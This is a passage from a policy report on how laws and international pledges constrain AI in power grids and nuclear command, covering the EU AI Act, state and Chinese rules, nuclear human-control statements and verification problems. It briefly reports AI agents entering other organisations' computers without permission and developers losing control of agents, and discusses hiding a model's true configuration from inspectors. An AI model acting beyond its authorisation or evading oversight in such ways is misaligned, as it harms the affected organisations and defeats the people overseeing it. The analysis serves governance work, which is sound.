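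Once the agent is running, the utility must assign trained people to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months. The utility has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities check compliance. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems whose developer also built the underlying model, but not those used in infrastructure. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

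The Act does allow a limited form of staged trust. A provider may test a high-risk system in real conditions before certifying it, if people can reverse or disregard its decisions. The test may last six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. The battery system needed at least 15 months to get from shadow mode to wider action, so its operator would have to certify it before it completed those stages.

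### Montana and China

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the government. Any limit the state places on the lawful private use of computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. When an AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, the act also requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

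This duty begins after deployment, so the utility could switch on the breaker agent first and write the policy later. The section requires no advance approval and creates no inspector or fine of its own. The bill as first introduced would have required a way to disable the AI system and return control to people, which would have been more useful to a control room than a written policy. Lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio also proposed right-to-compute measures in 2025.

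China relies more on limiting access. Its revised rules on power monitoring systems, in effect since January 2025, apply to companies that run the computers controlling power plants and grids. Before connecting anything, they must use one-way isolation devices to separate the network that controls equipment from the office network. The National Energy Administration supervises them. Under the Cybersecurity Law as amended from 2026, the worst failures to protect critical systems can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

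These rules would let a model outside the control network receive grid data but not have a live connection to the breakers. They would restrict an agent installed inside that network much less. That difference will matter more as adoption spreads, since the Chinese government wants the energy industry to be using at least five specialised large models extensively by 2027.

Few countries appear to have settled rules on what a deployed AI system may do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of contributors, assessed public information from 24 countries up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for constraining AI systems' permissions and controlling deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses. These figures cover rules for frontier AI in general, so a country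 could lack such arrangements and still have strict, older rules for its power grid.

### Rules for developers

Some rules, such as Illinois' audit law, apply to the company that made the model. An audit of the developer may reveal poor testing or weak security, and fixing these problems would benefit every utility that uses the model. But the auditor doesn't normally see the utility's control room, where an employee gives the agent its login.

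The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same limitation and is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but the utility isn't a party to it. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, though a company that broke its promise might be embarrassed.

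European Union law requires companies that supply a model for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. If a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share its documentation and known weaknesses. The provider can avoid this second duty by clearly prohibiting such a change. This exemption is fair to a developer that never intended its chatbot to control electrical equipment, but a utility that ignored the prohibition would have to prove the system safe with less information.

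### Which rule would have stopped the agent?

| Rule | Before the utility switches the agent on | After the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| US reliability standards | Probably stop it, because the model runs on a supplier's servers or because the coordinator rejects it. | Investigation and possible fines. |
| December 2025 guidance | Advises against it. | No penalty. |
| EU AI Act | Doesn't stop it in December 2026. From December 2027, may stop it if the utility can't show effective oversight. | From December 2027, a report within two days and possible fines, unless the agent is exempt. |
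| Montana's act | Doesn't stop it. | The utility must have a risk management policy. |
| China's power rules | Stop it, because the model is outside the control network. | Orders to correct the fault and possible fines. |
| Illinois' audit law and the White House accord | Don't stop it. | May prompt the developer to improve its model. |

The rules most likely to have prevented this blackout come from the older fields of cybersecurity and grid engineering. They would have worked because the utility chose a remote model. If it had installed a downloadable model inside its control network, the best remaining barrier would have been the American review of automatic schemes, which would have applied only if the agent counted as such a scheme. Regulators could cover this case by requiring approval for any software that can open a transmission breaker without human action, whatever method it uses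 to decide.

### Objections on cost and delay

The European electricity industry worries about paying for compliance that adds little safety. Its trade association, Eurelectric (2025), asked the Commission to limit the high-risk category to AI that directly affects safety components and to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". The request is reasonable for a program that checks photographs of newly installed meters. The draft guidelines already exclude that program, along with demand forecasting and most predictive maintenance, which resolves much of the industry's objection.

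Compliance costs small companies more per customer. If documents and testing cost $1 million, a utility with two million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while one with 10,000 pays $100. Suppliers can spread this cost over many buyers by certifying a standard product, and the EU lets smaller providers submit simplified documentation. Neither measure helps much if a small utility builds its own agent, but a company that can't afford to test an agent probably shouldn't let it open circuit breakers.

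Developers and operators also complained that the EU's deadline would arrive before the technical standards they needed in order to comply. The EU accepted this and postponed the deadline, citing late standards and unprepared national authorities. Without standards, two careful companies could interpret the same duty differently and both pay for the wrong tests.

The delay leaves infrastructure systems without these duties for another 16 months, while frontier models keep becoming more capable. Some of the duties don't need an elaborate standard. Utilities already know how to keep a log, name the person in charge and test a stop button, so the EU could have kept the original date for those duties.

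Rules can also delay tools that make infrastructure safer. A fallen power line may start a wildfire while a utility spends a year certifying a system to detect such lines. Regulators can reduce this risk by reviewing whether the system is useful separately from how much authority it should have. The tool could start by alerting an operator, who can cut the power, while the regulator decides whether the tool may open the breaker itself.

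The draft EU guidelines leave systems used solely for cybersecurity out of the high-risk infrastructure category, so a utility could use AI to find intruders without meeting the duties for high-risk systems. But the European Commission's example is a system that only alerts staff and operates independently of the equipment controls. A defensive agent that can cut a control room off from its substations should not be exempt just because its contract labels it "cybersecurity".

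## What have states promised each other, and can it be checked?

Regulators can inspect a power company in their own country, but no government can inspect a rival's nuclear command centre, where a false alarm could kill people on the other side of the world. Most nuclear-armed states have therefore declared that people, not AI, will stay in control of nuclear weapons. These declarations vary in scope, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether states keep them.

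### What each country has said

The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Several statements come from review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| State | Date and forum | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| UK | June 2022, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
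| US, UK and France | August 2022, joint paper for the NPT review conference | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| US and China | November 2024, leaders' meeting in Peru | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Reply to the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
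| China | November 2025, white paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Russia | 2026, national report to the NPT review conference | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
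| US | May 2026, national report to the NPT review conference | "in all cases" a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use |
| Israel and North Korea | None listed | None listed |

France's 2026 report referred to the 2022 paper. The three countries that wrote the broad "informing and executing" wording also endorsed it at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as did Pakistan.

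Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about how it controls them. North Korea instead passed a law in September 2022 that orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't make clear whether a machine like Perimeter would launch the strike or officers with standing orders would.

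The narrowest promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system discards a faint radar track as noise before any officer sees it. This keeps a possible attack from the president, but it doesn't break the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, because the president still makes any decision to use nuclear weapons. It may well break the 2022 joint paper, because deciding whether to report a track seems "critical to informing" the president.

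The broad wording is much better suited to the ways AI can influence a leader who formally makes the decision, but it is harder to apply. Conventional radar filters have discarded noise automatically for decades, so a literal reading would prohibit equipment that nobody objects to. A government that wanted to avoid the promise could then argue that its new AI filter isn't "critical" either.

The American wording has also changed. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report uses the phrase "in all cases" but omits the one about critical actions. One officer who reads an AI-written summary before it reaches the president could arguably satisfy the newer text. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the old policy, and the change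 may be only editorial.

### From Peru to the United Nations

The Biden–Xi statement took more than a year to negotiate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He valued the statement mainly because it showed the two countries could agree on something about AI.

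The newspaper describes that agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The text the leaders approved is much narrower and covers only the decision to use the weapons. A worried government might misread the promise the same way, then feel cheated when it learned what a rival was doing.

Mexico proposed a wider commitment at the UN in 2025. The disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor*). The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book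 2026*, 2026). This covers whole systems rather than one decision, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

None of the nuclear weapons states voted for the resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed it, and France, Israel and North Korea appear to have done so in committee. At least two of these governments, the American and the French, had previously promised the broad human control that the resolution called for.

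A government can intend to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons and still not want countries without such weapons to supervise how it does so. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats gave a similar reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general. They said it risked leading towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. According to the United Nations, that resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voting against.

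The 2026 NPT review conference could have turned the separate national reports into a common text. It ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. The promises in the reports remain, but each government can interpret its own. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to carry out or enforce the principle.

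### Autonomous weapons

Negotiations on conventional weapons have advanced further, though slowly, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

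António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In a UN committee where a majority is enough, 163 states had called in October for negotiations on an instrument.

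The willing countries could write a stricter treaty elsewhere, as countries did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several European countries near Russia have recently left it. A weak agreement that includes the largest armed forces might therefore prevent more harm than a strict one without them, or it might only delay the strict one.

The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), so the remaining dispute is partly about legal force. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that these talks had also shaped the debate on human control over nuclear forces. They warn that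 conventional weapons with AI could attack nuclear command systems, which no promise about the launch decision would prevent.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China. According to the Los Angeles Times, this changed in spring 2026, when the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

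Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on military AI in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

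These are very different promises. If a president approves an air campaign on Monday and a thousand drones choose their own targets until Friday, a person was involved in launching the operation but not in most of the decisions to attack. The second version would permit this, and the first would not.

China's account is vaguer than either. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is also unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November or settled how the warning channel would operate.

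Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

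The United States and Russia used to verify limits on their long-range nuclear weapons under New START, a treaty that expired in February 2026. They told each other where their missiles were and gave each missile an identifying number. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and used satellites to monitor the other's bases between inspections.

Inspections worked because missiles are large and hard to change quickly. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. Inspectors who examine 20 missiles at random have an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. The country can't easily remove the extra warheads in the hours between learning which base the inspectors have chosen and letting them in.

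An AI system's owner can change it before inspectors reach it. If a launch system needs an officer's approval, its owner might remove that requirement by changing one setting, then restore it when inspectors arrive. Even two hundred random inspections would find nothing. The owner could also show inspectors one model and keep a copy of another on a computer they don't know about.

Cryptography solves a small part of this problem. A program can calculate a short fingerprint of a model, and changing even one number in the model produces a different fingerprint. A country could give its rival the fingerprint in advance, and an inspector could later confirm that the model on a particular computer was the declared one without seeing how it worked. But the inspector couldn't tell whether that computer handled real warnings or how much the officers relied on the model's output.

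Inspection would expose secrets too. An inspector who learned which heat patterns a warning model treats as a launch would know how to hide a real launch or fake one. A country keeping its promise would therefore have a good reason to refuse inspection, so refusal would not be evidence of cheating. Missile inspections raised a similar problem, and the treaty let the host cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without studying the design. Nobody has built an equivalent cover for a warning system. It would have to show that a person's judgment matters while hiding what that person sees.

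Human control also depends partly on officers' habits. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which officers question every AI assessment, but the same officers might accept them all at three in the morning, and even their own government might not know.

### Measures that need no treaty

Governments can make some of these systems safer without checking on each other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and regular reviews of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Because of AI, reviewers would now have to question both assumptions and find out where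 it is in use.

The main attraction of a review is that a country benefits from its own even if its rival never does one. The full report would list weaknesses, so a government would keep it secret. But it could announce that the review had taken place, who had led it and perhaps how many recommendations it had accepted. A rival would learn little from that and have little reason to believe the review was thorough.

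The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organisation, has proposed a common risk-assessment framework for AI in NC3, so that agencies judge proposed uses by the same standard. Without one, the office that buys satellites might treat a filter for faint tracks as routine maintenance, while the office that runs the warning centre treats the same filter as critical. A government could publish the framework's questions so that rivals can see which dangers it takes seriously. It could keep the answers secret, since they would reveal where AI is in use and how much harm a fault or an attack there could do.

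Agreeing on shared definitions would require states to reveal even less secret information, but it is politically difficult. Su and colleagues found that countries don't agree on what nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes, so two governments could sign the same statement about it and promise different things. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition is much broader.

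Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. It doesn't, which could be a reason to define them or an excuse to avoid the subject. A practical approach would be to list the steps from warning to launch and negotiate which ones require a person to act. If a government resisted that requirement at one step, it would suggest to rivals that it was using AI there or planning to.

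An incident channel would work more like a telephone hotline. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thought a likely trigger for the US–China channel would be an AI agent that entered the other country's computers without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

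If the channel covered every unauthorised entry, it could fill up with minor cases, since OpenAI's agents alone may have affected more than 100 organisations. If it covered only serious harm, warnings would often come after the damage. Governments also can't pass on what their companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face attack for a week.

A warning would reveal that a developer had lost control of an agent, and often which weakness the agent had used. The recipient would presumably repair that weakness, which the sender's intelligence service might have preferred to keep open. The recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, but a government could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. The channel is still worth having for an incident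 that reaches nuclear command, because silence would look worse. Sisson thinks news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders.

Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For warning systems, they could share the kinds of false data they use in tests but not the results. If American engineers explained how to test a model with a realistic training tape, like the one that caused the 1979 alarm, Chinese engineers could run the same test in private. Americans would be safer if the Chinese system passed. But a list of tests could also show a rival what the engineers had overlooked, so each side would probably share only tests for faults it had already fixed.

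These modest measures may be close to the limit of what is possible, as Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said of the September summit's results. He pointed out that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has reason to resist anything that might slow it down.

### Are unverified promises worth anything?

A sceptic would say that a promise doesn't bind states if nobody can check it, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a strong precedent for this view. The convention bans biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

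The usual reply is that a promise raises the price of getting caught. Let B be the benefit of breaking it, q the chance of discovery and C the cost if others find out. Breaking it pays when

B > q × C.

A public promise increases C, the penalty for being caught, because allies and voters react more angrily to a broken commitment than to a policy they merely dislike. Inspection increases q, the chance of discovery. If q is 2% instead of 50%, C has to be 25 times as high to deter the same violation. For secret software q may be lower still, although defectors and contractors who leak keep it above zero.

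Promises can also constrain a government's own officials, even when no other country checks compliance. An American officer who proposed an automatic launch system today would have to explain why it didn't contradict a national report to the NPT conference and a policy that Congress wrote into law. The human-in-the-loop promise has survived a change of president, and the Trump administration repeated it only months after voting against the UN resolution.

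The evidence from China is harder to interpret. The study of requests for AI by China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. The promise may be guiding what they buy, or Xi may not want to share the decision with a machine regardless of the promise. Secret requests might also be missing from the study.

How far a promise can be trusted depends on what a country would gain by breaking it. Biological weapons offered the Soviet Union an advantage that worked best in secret. But a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. A leader might still secretly want one as insurance against being killed in a first strike, but most leaders have little reason to break a promise to make the launch decision themselves. The Biden–Xi statement is therefore fairly believable without inspection, though it probably changed little for the same reason.

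By contrast, states could gain from breaking the promise to keep people involved in everything that informs the decision, because AI could give them faster and more confident warnings. They could hide how the warnings were produced, and officers might come to depend on them without anyone deciding that they should. Keeping this promise would also reduce the danger much more, so even partial evidence of compliance would be most valuable here. Governments could start by stating publicly which steps they count as critical, since without that even their own inspectors cannot tell whether the promise is being kept.
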